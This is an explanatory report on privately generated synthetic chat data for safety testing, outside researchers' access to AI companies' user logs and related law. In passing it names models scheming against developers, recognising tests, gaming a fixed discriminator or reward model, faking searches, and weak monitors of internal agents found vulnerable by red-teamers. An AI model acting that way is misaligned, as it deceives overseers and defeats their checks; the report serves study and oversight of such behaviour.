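The third approach uses private texts as examples in the model's prompt. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) has the model write one synthetic text from a batch of private ones. With a batch of seven, the model scores the possible next tokens eight times, once with each private text in the prompt and once with none. The run without private text shows what the model would write from general knowledge.

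Software then works out how far each private run differs from the public one, limits every difference to between −C and C, and adds the average difference to the public scores:

combined score = public score + (1/B) × Σ clip(private scoreᵢ − public score)

Here B is the number of private texts. The model picks the next token at random, favouring those with high scores, and this randomness serves as the noise. Grammar and common knowledge add no privacy loss because they are already in the public scores. For a text of up to T tokens, the privacy loss is proportional to T × C²/B², so it grows with the length of the text and shrinks as the batch gets larger.

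But larger batches yield fewer synthetic texts, because each private text can go into only one batch. One test collection had 1,013 court cases, enough for at most eight synthetic texts at a batch size of 127.

The private texts also improved the output only modestly. On hospital discharge notes, InvisibleInk scored about 71% to 74% at ε = 10 on MAUVE, which measures how similar two collections of text are. The same model scored 68.6% without any private notes.

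### Which methods keep the data eyes-off?

"Eyes-off" normally means the developers who use the data never see individual records. A company could meet that standard with any of these methods if software carried out every step. *DP-RFT* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the model that generates the synthetic text may not receive the private text either.

| Method | What the generator receives | Eyes-off in the stricter sense |
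|---|---|---|
| Private fine-tuning | Private text, as training data | No |
| InvisibleInk | Private text, in its prompt | No |
| Private Evolution and Aug-PE | Its own texts, selected by noisy votes | Yes |
| DP-RFT | Noisy scores for its own texts | Yes |

Even the last two require an embedding model to process every private conversation. The company can run that model where the logs are stored and let only the noisy results out.

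### DP-RFT

Aug-PE is limited to what an untrained model happens to write. In February 2026, Xu and colleagues at Microsoft, New York University and the University of Southern California published a method for training the generator without showing it any private text. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and learns from a numerical reward.

They tested it on several collections, including 10,000 WildChat conversations that they treated as private. A prompt asks the generator, a small Qwen model, for a conversation with a certain topic, task and tone, such as an inquisitive user researching a health question. An embedding model then scores how similar the result is to each private conversation. Software caps each score at c, adds the scores up, adds Gaussian noise and divides by the number of private conversations, N:

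reward = (1/N) × (Σ min(similarityⱼ, c) + noise)

The noise has standard deviation σ × c × √s, where s is the number of synthetic conversations scored together. The factor of √s is there because one private conversation affects all s rewards. For WildChat, c was 0.8, and σ was 52.5 at ε = 1. If s was 128, the training batch size, the noise in each reward had a standard deviation of about 0.05 at ε = 1 and about 0.014 at ε = 4, while a typical similarity was about 0.3. Training took 200 steps.

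The reward drops to zero if GPT-4o judges that the conversation doesn't follow the prompt. This check stops the generator from exploiting quirks of the embedding model. In a test on medical abstracts, removing the check raised average similarity from 0.47 to 0.56 but made the text less useful for training other models.

To evaluate the WildChat results, Xu and colleagues trained two small models, GPT-2 and a version of BERT, on 2,000 synthetic conversations and measured how often each correctly predicted the next token in real conversations. For comparison, they trained the same models directly on 2,000 real conversations with DP-SGD. This is the private fine-tuning in the table, and it produces no synthetic conversations.

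| | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 accuracy (%)** | | | | |
| DP-RFT | 45.0 | 45.3 | 45.4 | 45.3 |
| Aug-PE | 43.5 | 43.7 | 43.6 | 42.4 |
| Private fine-tuning | 47.1 | 47.6 | 48.0 | 51.0 |
| **BERT accuracy (%)** | | | | |
| DP-RFT | 13.9 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 13.9 |
| Aug-PE | 13.6 | 13.8 | 14.0 | 13.3 |
| Private fine-tuning | 5.3 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 19.6 |
| **Embedding distance (lower is better)** | | | | |
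| DP-RFT | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Aug-PE | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

DP-RFT was more accurate than Aug-PE at every privacy budget (ε), although the difference with BERT was tiny. It was less accurate than private fine-tuning with GPT-2. With BERT, private fine-tuning did badly at every privacy budget, partly because BERT wasn't designed to predict the next token. Using all 10,000 real conversations brought its accuracy to between 12.8% and 13.9%, just below DP-RFT's.

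DP-RFT did clearly worse than Aug-PE on embedding distance, which compares the generated and private collections as a whole. Lower is better on this measure. The untrained Qwen model scored 1.06, and real conversations scored 0.07. Xu and colleagues suggest that Aug-PE's conversations are more varied. DP-RFT's reward may explain this, because it is highest for text that resembles the whole private collection on average. DP-RFT's conversations had an average similarity of 0.30 to 0.31 to the private ones, compared with 0.28 for real conversations, so DP-RFT is probably generating too many typical conversations.

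The privacy guarantee covers one conversation, not everything a user wrote. It may also be incomplete for WildChat. To make the structure of the generated conversations more realistic, the reward for WildChat had two extra terms, which compare the number of words per turn and the overlap in wording with those in private conversations. The published procedure and proof cover only the similarity score, and Xu and colleagues don't say whether they capped the extra terms or added noise to them. If they didn't, the stated values of ε don't hold for the WildChat results.

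### How three users disappear

Suppose each real conversation counts as a vote for the synthetic conversation closest to it, and a company adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each vote count, the same amount that Yu and colleagues used. Before noise, a synthetic conversation about a forgotten dose of medicine has 400 votes. Another, about tablets stuck on the other side of the water, has only three, including one from the nurse's conversation in March.

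The first candidate's noisy count will be between 380 and 420 about 95% of the time, so it survives. The second candidate, the ferry one, will usually get between −17 and 23, while a candidate with no votes will usually get between −20 and 20. The ferry candidate would therefore get a higher count than a candidate with no votes only 58% of the time.

The company also has to discard candidates that did well by luck. Among 1,000 empty candidates, one or two will probably get more than 30 votes from noise alone. If the company drops everything below 30, the ferry candidate has about a 0.3% chance of surviving. A candidate with 50 votes would survive 98% of the time. But if those 50 votes were split evenly among five similar candidates, each would have only about a 2% chance.

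McMillan and colleagues show that splitting votes can remove much larger groups, even without noise. In their example, 70% of the records belong to one group and 30% to another, and the company wants three synthetic texts. The company starts with two texts for the larger group and one for the smaller, which is the right mix, and makes two variations of each. The larger group's votes are split over four variations, with 17.5% each, and the smaller group's over two, with 15% each, so the top three all belong to the larger group. The smaller group then has no candidates left and may never get one back.

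DP-RFT has a similar problem because its reward is the average similarity to all the real conversations. Suppose a synthetic conversation about the ferry has a similarity of 0.8 to the three real ones and 0.2 to the other 9,997. Its reward before noise is 0.2002, while a typical conversation gets about 0.3. A developer can still prompt for a conversation about a missed ferry, but the reward will favour versions that resemble typical conversations.

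### Leaving rare text out on purpose

Some researchers treat the loss of rare text as a privacy feature. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for text that never leaves users' devices in readable form. Each device turns its text into an embedding and finds which of many small regions it falls into. Randomly selected devices send an encrypted label for their region to a server, which keeps only the regions that enough devices report. The devices in those regions then send their embeddings, with noise added and split between two servers so that neither can read them alone. The servers recover only a noisy average for each region, and a model turns that average into text.

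The researchers count a text as infrequent if fewer than 100 texts, including itself, are close to it. Differential privacy allows a synthetic text to resemble a rare real one by chance, which could still upset the person who wrote it, so the method is designed to make this very unlikely. With some rewording by GPT-2, the method matched or slightly beat Aug-PE on LMSYS-Chat at ε = 4, covering 82% of the frequent texts compared with 80%, but these figures leave out the infrequent texts. On two other collections of user queries, the synthetic texts covered 97% and 39% of the frequent texts, but only 41% and 3.9% of all texts.

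The method handles one text per user, so the experiment doesn't test whole conversations. The method also removes the users who are hardest for a safety evaluator to find elsewhere.

Unusual people don't necessarily get better protection in return. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on synthetic text from three kinds of private generator. For unusual records, the best attack scored an AUC of 0.79 to 0.83 without differential privacy and 0.55 to 0.65 with it, where 0.5 is random guessing. Differential privacy reduced leakage for everyone, but less for unusual records than for randomly chosen ones. About a tenth of the records accounted for roughly 40% of the remaining vulnerability.

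A company can't simply remove that tenth beforehand, because Sun and colleagues found that the most exposed records changed from one generator to another and that no property of the text predicted which they would be. The nurse's conversation could therefore leave a detectable trace in the synthetic data without contributing a useful test case.

### What this means for safety tests

People in crisis and people with unusual needs make up a small share of an assistant's users. A simulator built from differentially private conversations may rarely or never play them. Generating more conversations from the same release won't help, because the noise has already removed these users.

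Overall test results may not reveal that a group of users is missing. Suppose an assistant fails in 1% of ordinary conversations and 50% of conversations with users in crisis, which make up one conversation in 1,000. Its true failure rate is 1.05%. If the test leaves out users in crisis, the measured rate is 1.00%, which gives the developer no reason to suspect the omission.

Several remedies are possible, each with its own cost.

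With more logs, a rare need would get more votes while the noise stayed the same. A need that appears three times in 10,000 conversations would get about 3,000 votes in 10 million. But Aug-PE keeps only the candidates with the most votes. If it kept 2,000, they could average close to 5,000 votes each, and the ferry example could still be dropped.

McMillan and colleagues propose GAPE, a version of Private Evolution that picks candidates from different parts of the data instead of just the most popular ones. The smallest group it is guaranteed to keep grows roughly with the square root of the number of records, so 100 times as many logs raise the minimum only about tenfold. GAPE would therefore help a group that makes up 30% of the data, but not a group of three people. It also needs a starting candidate near each group. In tests on medical abstracts and Reddit posts, GAPE covered more of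 the real data than Aug-PE when ε was large.

**Stratified collection.** Software could first sort the logs into groups, such as medicine, debt and self-harm, and generate conversations for each group separately. Medical conversations about missed ferries would then compete only with others about medicine. Three would still be too few, but 60 about any kind of transport problem might be enough. If each conversation belongs to only one group, the privacy budgets for different groups don't add up for that conversation. They can still add up for a person whose conversations fall into several groups, as the nurse's could.

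Smaller groups also leave less data to learn from. In Xu and colleagues' tests at ε = 4, cutting the private data from 10,000 to 2,000 conversations lowered BERT's accuracy from 13.9% to 8.3%.

**A separate budget for rare groups.** To make three votes stand out, the company would have to cut the noise from 10 to about 1. For a single set of counts, with the same δ as in Yu and colleagues' work, this raises ε from about 0.4 to about 5. A result could then be roughly 150 times as likely with the nurse's conversation as without it. People who write about seizures or suicidal thoughts would get the weakest protection, although exposure would often harm them most.

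A separate privacy budget may be better used to count a few needs that safety staff choose in advance, such as help for someone who can't reach a pharmacy. The counts would show which needs are common enough to matter. Clinicians or crisis-line workers could then write test cases, and people with those needs could knowingly donate conversations. This would cover situations that the synthetic data would miss, although patients invented by experts may not write like real ones.

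### Do the usual scores measure realism?

Embedding distance and next-token accuracy can reveal a bad generator because both usually worsen when synthetic conversations have the wrong topics or format. But good scores are weak evidence that the simulated users behave like real ones.

One reason is that the scores cover whole conversations. The WildChat conversations that Xu and colleagues used averaged 2,799 tokens, and assistants usually write much more than users do. Most of the tokens being predicted are therefore the assistant's, so a generator could improve its score without learning anything about how people write.

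The scores also hardly change with the privacy budget. GPT-2's accuracy with DP-RFT was 45.0% at ε = 1 and 45.3% without noise. This could mean that the noise does little damage to the synthetic text, or that the score depends mainly on things the generator can learn from very little private information. Bao and colleagues found the same pattern for Aug-PE. They argue that the votes show how many real texts are near a candidate but not in which direction it should change, so less noise doesn't help much.

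Poorly written synthetic text can still be useful training data. Vinod and colleagues tested a method that generated synthetic Yelp reviews of about 30 tokens or fewer. A classifier trained on them picked the right one of ten business categories about 57% of the time, probably because a few keywords were enough to identify the category.

The most relevant evidence in Xu and colleagues' paper is a comparison of words per turn. DP-RFT matched the overall distribution better, but Aug-PE better reproduced its two peaks, one from users' short messages and one from assistants' long replies. For a user simulator, that difference may matter more than two points of accuracy.

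Simulator researchers measure behaviour more directly. Gul, Laban and colleagues introduced UserLM-2.0, a successor to UserLM, in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (October 2026). They found that real users reveal about 56% of what they want in their first message, compared with 70% to 77% for two general-purpose models told to act as users. Real users also need 34 words to convey each requirement, compared with 59 for UserLM-2.0. None of the studies of private text generation described here made similar measurements.

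Gul and colleagues' training results also give a reason to doubt scores from a fixed model. They rewarded their simulator for fooling a discriminator, a model that classifies users as simulated or real. When they kept the discriminator fixed, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 steps by writing longer messages and taking fewer turns. Only 11.3% of its conversations passed the final tests for naturalness, compared with 71.8% when they kept retraining the discriminator. DP-RFT's embedding model is also fixed, so its generator could learn to exploit it in a similar way.

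### No differentially private user simulator yet

No published study appears to have trained a user simulator with differential privacy and measured how it behaves. Yu and colleagues used private synthetic text to train assistants, but they didn't simulate users. *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025) overlooks their work when it says that earlier studies used such text only to train classifiers.

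Developers who train simulators on private logs describe weaker protection than differential privacy. *TRACER* (2026) removes personal identifiers from the 36,841 customer-service conversations it uses, some of which concern healthcare and legal advice. *DIAL* (2025) describes its training data as anonymised conversations. Gul and colleagues warn that a simulator trained on real users' messages could repeat private information, but they leave privacy-aware training to future work.

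Researchers could run the missing experiment on public data by training UserLM on WildChat with DP-SGD at several values of ε and checking at which values its messages become longer, more polite or more forthcoming. UserLM-2.0 would be harder to make private because its discriminator also learns from real messages. The discriminator's training would need noise too, and because it is retrained every 25 steps, each retraining would use some of the privacy budget.

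## What do AI companies let outside researchers see?

Researchers outside the AI companies can test a public product, get special access to a model, have a company run their questions over its logs, or send staff to work inside the company. Only the third option is designed to draw on ordinary users' conversations, and researchers see totals and short descriptions of those conversations instead of their text.

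The table shows the arrangements as of December 2026. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Anthropic Insights is the summarising system formerly called Clio.

| Arrangement | Does it reach users' conversations? | Who approves the questions? | Who can redact or delay publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product or downloadable model | No | Nobody | Nobody |
| Special access to a model | Not normally | The company decides what to provide | Depends on the agreement; the company can often redact |
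| Anthropic Insights pilot | Only as totals and descriptions | Anthropic's legal and privacy staff | Anthropic, on four grounds |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Possibly; customer data is one of the things Anthropic can redact | METR makes its own assessments | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories but can't block a report |
| Outside assessors inside OpenAI | Not among the materials described | OpenAI and the assessor agree the scope | OpenAI can redact and can ask for delays |

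### Access to models without users

Anyone can test a publicly released model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba that METR did without the companies' involvement. METR had to supply all the prompts for those tests itself.

Most of METR's other assessments were partnerships with the developer. METR accepts no payment for them, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and free use of their models. The main advantage of a partnership is that the tester has more time, because work can start before release. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the US and UK AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers. It had given assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates. OpenAI reports that outside groups tested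 GPT-5 for deception, cyberattacks and planning laboratory work, among other things.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a nearly finished model is not enough. It points out that a model can do serious damage inside the company long before release, and that many risks depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. Apollo also cites evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, as a limitation. Real conversations would help with this, since models rarely mistake them for tests, but early access to a model doesn't include them.

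Google and Meta have also given outsiders some access. Both took part with Anthropic and OpenAI in a METR study of the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. The companies could ask for redactions, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that it notes every redaction important to the evaluators' conclusions. Because the study covered only internal agents, it doesn't show how Gemini or Meta AI behaves with the public. Google has used its Urania system to publish findings about Gemini conversations, but its own staff chose the questions.

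### Outside questions, answered by Anthropic's software

Anthropic's pilot comes closest to independent research on private logs. The company believes it was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data. Three groups took part, a Stanford lab that studies language technology, an Oxford lab that studies how people process information, and METR. Anthropic ran each group's questions over roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

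A study went through several rounds of approval. The researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation, such as whether the assistant pushed back on the user, and Anthropic's staff helped them phrase the questions for the system. Claude first answered the questions on WildChat, so the researchers could compare its answers with the public text and revise the questions one last time. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final version before it was used on any real logs. Afterwards, staff read every cluster description before passing it to the researchers.

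The researchers had about 60 days to analyse the results. Anthropic could review their write-ups only for user privacy, information that would help people break its usage policies, confidential company information, and accuracy. It asked for some corrections to the descriptions of its method. Under the agreements, the groups can publish findings that embarrass the company.

Anthropic removed or edited little of what came out:

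| Group | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

These were mostly descriptions of how people got around Claude's safeguards. Anthropic left in most of the clusters about misuse and told the researchers why it had changed or removed the others. The Oxford figure excludes one whole question, which Anthropic dropped because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading clusters.

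That dropped question points to a problem with the method. Nobody reads the conversations, so a badly worded question can give a wrong answer without anybody noticing. Anthropic's own researchers deal with this by revising their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. WildChat was a poor substitute for Claude conversations, since its users tend to make casual and creative requests. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations.

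Anthropic advises against using the clusters to measure how common a harm is, which further limits what safety researchers can learn from them. Its appendix on the pilot warns that the instructions for naming clusters favour clear descriptions of harm, and that Claude itself tends to name a problem even when it is minor. For instance, ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". When Anthropic first tested the system, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit the description of their cluster, but that test covered only topics, not judgements about how the assistant behaved or how the user felt.

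Suppose a researcher wants to know how often Claude warns people with epilepsy against halving their tablets. The researcher could ask Claude to check each reply in a sample, which might include the fictional nurse's March conversation, and would get back a percentage. If the percentage looked wrong, the researcher couldn't open the conversations to check whether Claude had judged the replies correctly. If too few people had asked about halving tablets, the percentage might not be released.

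The groups' findings so far are mostly about how people use AI. The Stanford lab reports that in more than half of the conversations, people handed over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. They did this most when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money. The Oxford lab found that users pushed back when Claude refused or disagreed, though this pattern can't show which caused which. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. METR checked Claude's time estimates against known completion times from an earlier study, and the two were correlated. Few safety questions can be checked against outside data in this way.

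Anthropic chose groups that it already knew and trusted, paid for all the runs, and kept the final decision about what data to share. The work began in February and the results appeared in August. The company calls the process slow and expensive, and hasn't yet decided whether it can expand it.

### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees nearly the same access as its own staff. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk evaluators, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks.

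The publication terms are strong for a voluntary arrangement. In *Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood" with employee-level access*, an article on a Ukrainian news site, Sizov (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it can't veto publication. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

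That list includes customer data, which suggests that METR might see some. But METR's task is to judge the company's risks, incidents and practices, not to survey how users fare, and a handful of conversations seen during an investigation couldn't provide a realistic sample for a simulator.

METR's reports show how much the withheld material can matter. On 20 October, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, but it called Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Some of the examples METR saw were missing from the public version, and they led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could warn readers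 of this, but readers couldn't examine those examples for themselves.

AI companies can redact much of the evidence in outside researchers' published reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it harder for readers to take the conclusions on trust.

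Anthropic gives its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, less access and narrower rights to publish.

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The pilot looked much more restrictive than the promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agrees that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

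Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to examine OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. They can use a handful of models, read those models' unedited reasoning, and read many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

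OpenAI can ask for redactions of any non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company. The complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes directly to that committee.

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are looking for signs that models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report any refusal to confirm.

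METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests may have missed, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role is closer to contract work than to independent assessment. He welcomes the pilot as a whole but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise.

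These terms give outsiders many transcripts, but mostly of models in training, in tests or at work for OpenAI's employees. OpenAI's general description of the access also covers training and evaluation data, which can include real ChatGPT conversations from users who let their chats be used to improve models, and the replayed ones described earlier. The descriptions of the four pilots don't mention either kind of conversation. An assessor could probably learn whether OpenAI's deception tests are well designed without learning how often ChatGPT deceives ordinary people.

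Even brief visits can be productive. METR lists two three-week exercises from 2026 in which visitors attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents. The visitors found new vulnerabilities in both exercises.

### What users agreed to

Companies often tell users that their conversations may be used to improve models. Users who accept this haven't necessarily agreed to let university researchers read those conversations. The consent terms therefore affect whose conversations are in a sample as well as who may see it.

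Anthropic's pilot left out Team, Enterprise and API customers. For the study of Claude Code, its programming tool, Anthropic used data only from consumers who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. It does not mention this condition for the Claude.ai samples, which came from Free, Pro and Max users. METR's results may therefore not generalize well to programmers who work under company contracts or who declined to share their data.

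Companies can share more with outside researchers when people consent more clearly. Under the terms for its interview studies, Anthropic may share participants' answers with outside researchers or journalists, subject to the choices participants make during the session. It may also combine the answers with aggregate summaries of participants' Claude use. An assistant could similarly ask its users for permission to share selected conversations. Users who agreed would not be typical, but researchers could read what they wrote.

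European data protection law also requires a company to state its purposes when it collects personal data, and later uses have to be compatible with them. The General Data Protection Regulation treats scientific research as compatible if there are suitable safeguards, so this rule alone doesn't forbid sharing data with researchers. The company still needs a legal basis, and health information needs an additional one. The nurse's conversations mention her epilepsy and a seizure, so a company would need that additional basis to share them.

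The law's allowance for research permits some uses that a company might otherwise have to refuse, but it does not require the company to share anything.

### When is a log anonymous?

Data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous data, so whether it applies depends largely on who could identify the people in the data. The EU's Court of Justice considered this question in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, which didn't have the key to the codes.

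The court held that coded data can be personal for the organisation that has the key and anonymous for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. But the Board still had to tell people at the start who might receive their comments, because the data were personal for the Board.

In principle, this helps researchers, because a conversation could be personal data at OpenAI but anonymous at a university that receives it without account details. But the argument works better for short coded comments than for long chats. A language model with web search can identify some people from ordinary facts about their work, and universities have access to such models. The nurse's letter, for example, would still fit only one person even if OpenAI deleted every key linking conversations to accounts.

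A simulator trained on deployment logs may not be anonymous either. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that AI models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, its developer has to show that the chance of someone obtaining personal data from the training set is insignificant, whether by extracting it from the model or through ordinary queries. Regulators have to consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

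A company that wanted to give researchers a simulator trained on private logs would therefore need the kind of leakage test that UserLM still lacks. The opinion leaves regulators to assess each case, so a company lawyer could reasonably advise against release even if the real risk were small.

Anthropic applies a similar standard to the pilot's results, using the criteria of singling out, linking and inference as set out in the Board's draft guidelines on anonymisation. It also uses the "motivated intruder" test from the UK's data protection regulator, and assumes the intruder has the most capable AI models available. An attack can count as successful even if it only narrows a description to a few real people. How few depends on the subject, and Anthropic worries much less about narrowing a description to twenty people who may be swimmers than to twenty who may be ending a relationship.

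### Can European researchers demand access?

The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to bring in independent evaluators in many cases, and to give some of them free access to their most capable models after release. This access can include a model's reasoning and versions with fewer safeguards. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused. The code covers access to models but gives researchers no right to read or query users' conversations.

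Article 40 of the Digital Services Act goes further by covering data that aren't public. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which can require a very large platform or search engine to provide data for studying systemic risks in the EU. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request if access would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness, but it can't choose the research questions. The detailed rules for this access took effect in October 2025.

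The article may not cover AI assistants. It applies only to services that the European Commission has designated, and the threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, but a service that passes the threshold must still be designated. If the designation covered only the search feature, researchers might still be unable to see conversations like the nurse's. A regulator would also have to decide whether a study justified access to private chats, and it might well allow access to counts but not to text.

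The Digital Services Act at least shows that an outside body can decide who gets access, whereas both companies decide this themselves in their present schemes.

### The dispute over 20 million conversations

A court has had to weigh privacy against access to ChatGPT logs. *The New York Times* and other news publishers are suing OpenAI in New York for copyright infringement, and wanted the logs to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. They first sought 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million consumer conversations from between December 2022 and November 2024, and the publishers accepted that number.

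OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations related to the publishers' work. It argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case and that users never expected a newspaper's lawyers to read them. It also pointed out that a conversation is more revealing than a single search query because it can contain a whole exchange about somebody's private life.

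The publishers replied that they needed the rest of the logs too. OpenAI argues that its use of their articles is fair, and to answer that, they wanted to see what ChatGPT produces in general, including when no article is involved. They would also have to trust OpenAI's search if the company picked the relevant conversations. They accused OpenAI of misleading its users about the privacy risk, since the company would remove identifying details itself and a court order would restrict who could see the logs.

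The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, sided with the publishers in November 2025 and refused to reconsider in December. She accepted that users had real privacy interests, but thought they were protected well enough because the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, the company would de-identify it, and the protective order would keep it confidential. On 5 January 2026, the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her order. He saw no requirement to choose the least intrusive method, and noted that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

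De-identification works poorly alone, so it was sensible to use other protections too. If the nurse's letter had been in the sample, a lawyer could have read that she was her island's only school nurse. The lawyer would not have been allowed to use this outside the case, and a judge could have punished a breach. A research contract can set the same terms, but a judge couldn't enforce them unless somebody sued.

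The ruling doesn't give researchers a right to logs. The publishers needed evidence for a claim in court, and a researcher who merely suspects that an assistant gives dangerous advice has no such claim. OpenAI also had some reason to object to handing over unrelated conversations. A search by a neutral expert might have satisfied both sides while disclosing far fewer people's chats.

### Does privacy require the present limits?

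Privacy is a good reason not to publish raw logs. Attackers can still find most conversations in WildChat after masking, and nobody can withdraw a file once others have copied it. Privacy is also a reason to limit the number of readers, since even a trustworthy researcher may recognise a neighbour in the logs.

Privacy is a weaker reason to exclude every outside researcher from the text of conversations. OpenAI already lets hundreds of contractors read ChatGPT conversations for Project Lily. A few vetted researchers could work under the same confidentiality rules, on the company's computers, and take away only their findings. Companies can respond that contractors work on improving the product, a use the company has disclosed, whereas research by others may need separate notice and a separate legal basis. But a company can write that notice, so it could remove this obstacle, at least for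 new conversations.

Anthropic's pilot also shows that outsiders can choose questions without reading the logs. The pilot limited repeated runs partly because the results took work to review, and more staff or better automatic checks might ease those limits. Reviewing each release protects people, so dropping the review would be a poor way to save time.

The opposite suspicion is that companies use privacy as an excuse to withhold data. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI* (2026), researchers complain that the companies release only the data they want others to see. One of them, Anka Reuel, objects that "there is no independent source to corroborate it". Anthropic's pilot addresses this only in part, because the outside groups rely on Claude to interpret its own conversations.

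The New York case provides some evidence for the suspicion, since OpenAI's argument for protecting users would also have helped it withhold evidence from an opponent. OpenAI had offered the 20 million conversations before it proposed to filter them. That doesn't prove bad faith, because the filtered version would have exposed fewer people.

But the companies don't give privacy as the reason for most of their restrictions on safety research. Anthropic says that some information would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. It redacted METR's evidence on AI research to avoid helping competitors. OpenAI forbids Transluce to publish results about its internal-only models, and those results come from tests that contain no customer conversations. Better anonymisation would not lift any of these restrictions.

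## What can outsiders evaluate without the logs?

Researchers who can't see a company's logs can replay public conversations, ask users to donate their chat histories, or invent users. OpenAI measured how well public conversations substitute for private logs by replaying old WildChat conversations with its recent models and comparing the results with how often the same models misbehaved in real use.

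### Replaying WildChat with new models

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new reply in 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. They graded the replies for the misbehaviours OpenAI tracks, then compared the rates with those in ChatGPT after each model's release.

The WildChat estimates were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private conversations. If a misbehaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, errors of this size would give an estimate of about 4 or 24 from WildChat, and about 6 or 18 from private data. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than the 50% expected from guessing.

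A blog post by Sheahan and Carroll, who also worked on the paper, adds two models, o3 and GPT-5, so some of its averages differ from the paper's. The averages above come from the paper because it compares public and private data on the same three models. Only the post has figures for agentic work and for other companies' models.

The post also found that about 95% of individual estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. An outsider could use such estimates to tell a common problem from a rare one, but not to check a company's claim that some misbehaviour has fallen by 30%.

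Old conversations can still reveal a new model's own faults. GPT-5.1's fake searches (calculator hacking) were about as common on WildChat as in ChatGPT, although people wrote the WildChat messages at least 18 months before the model's release.

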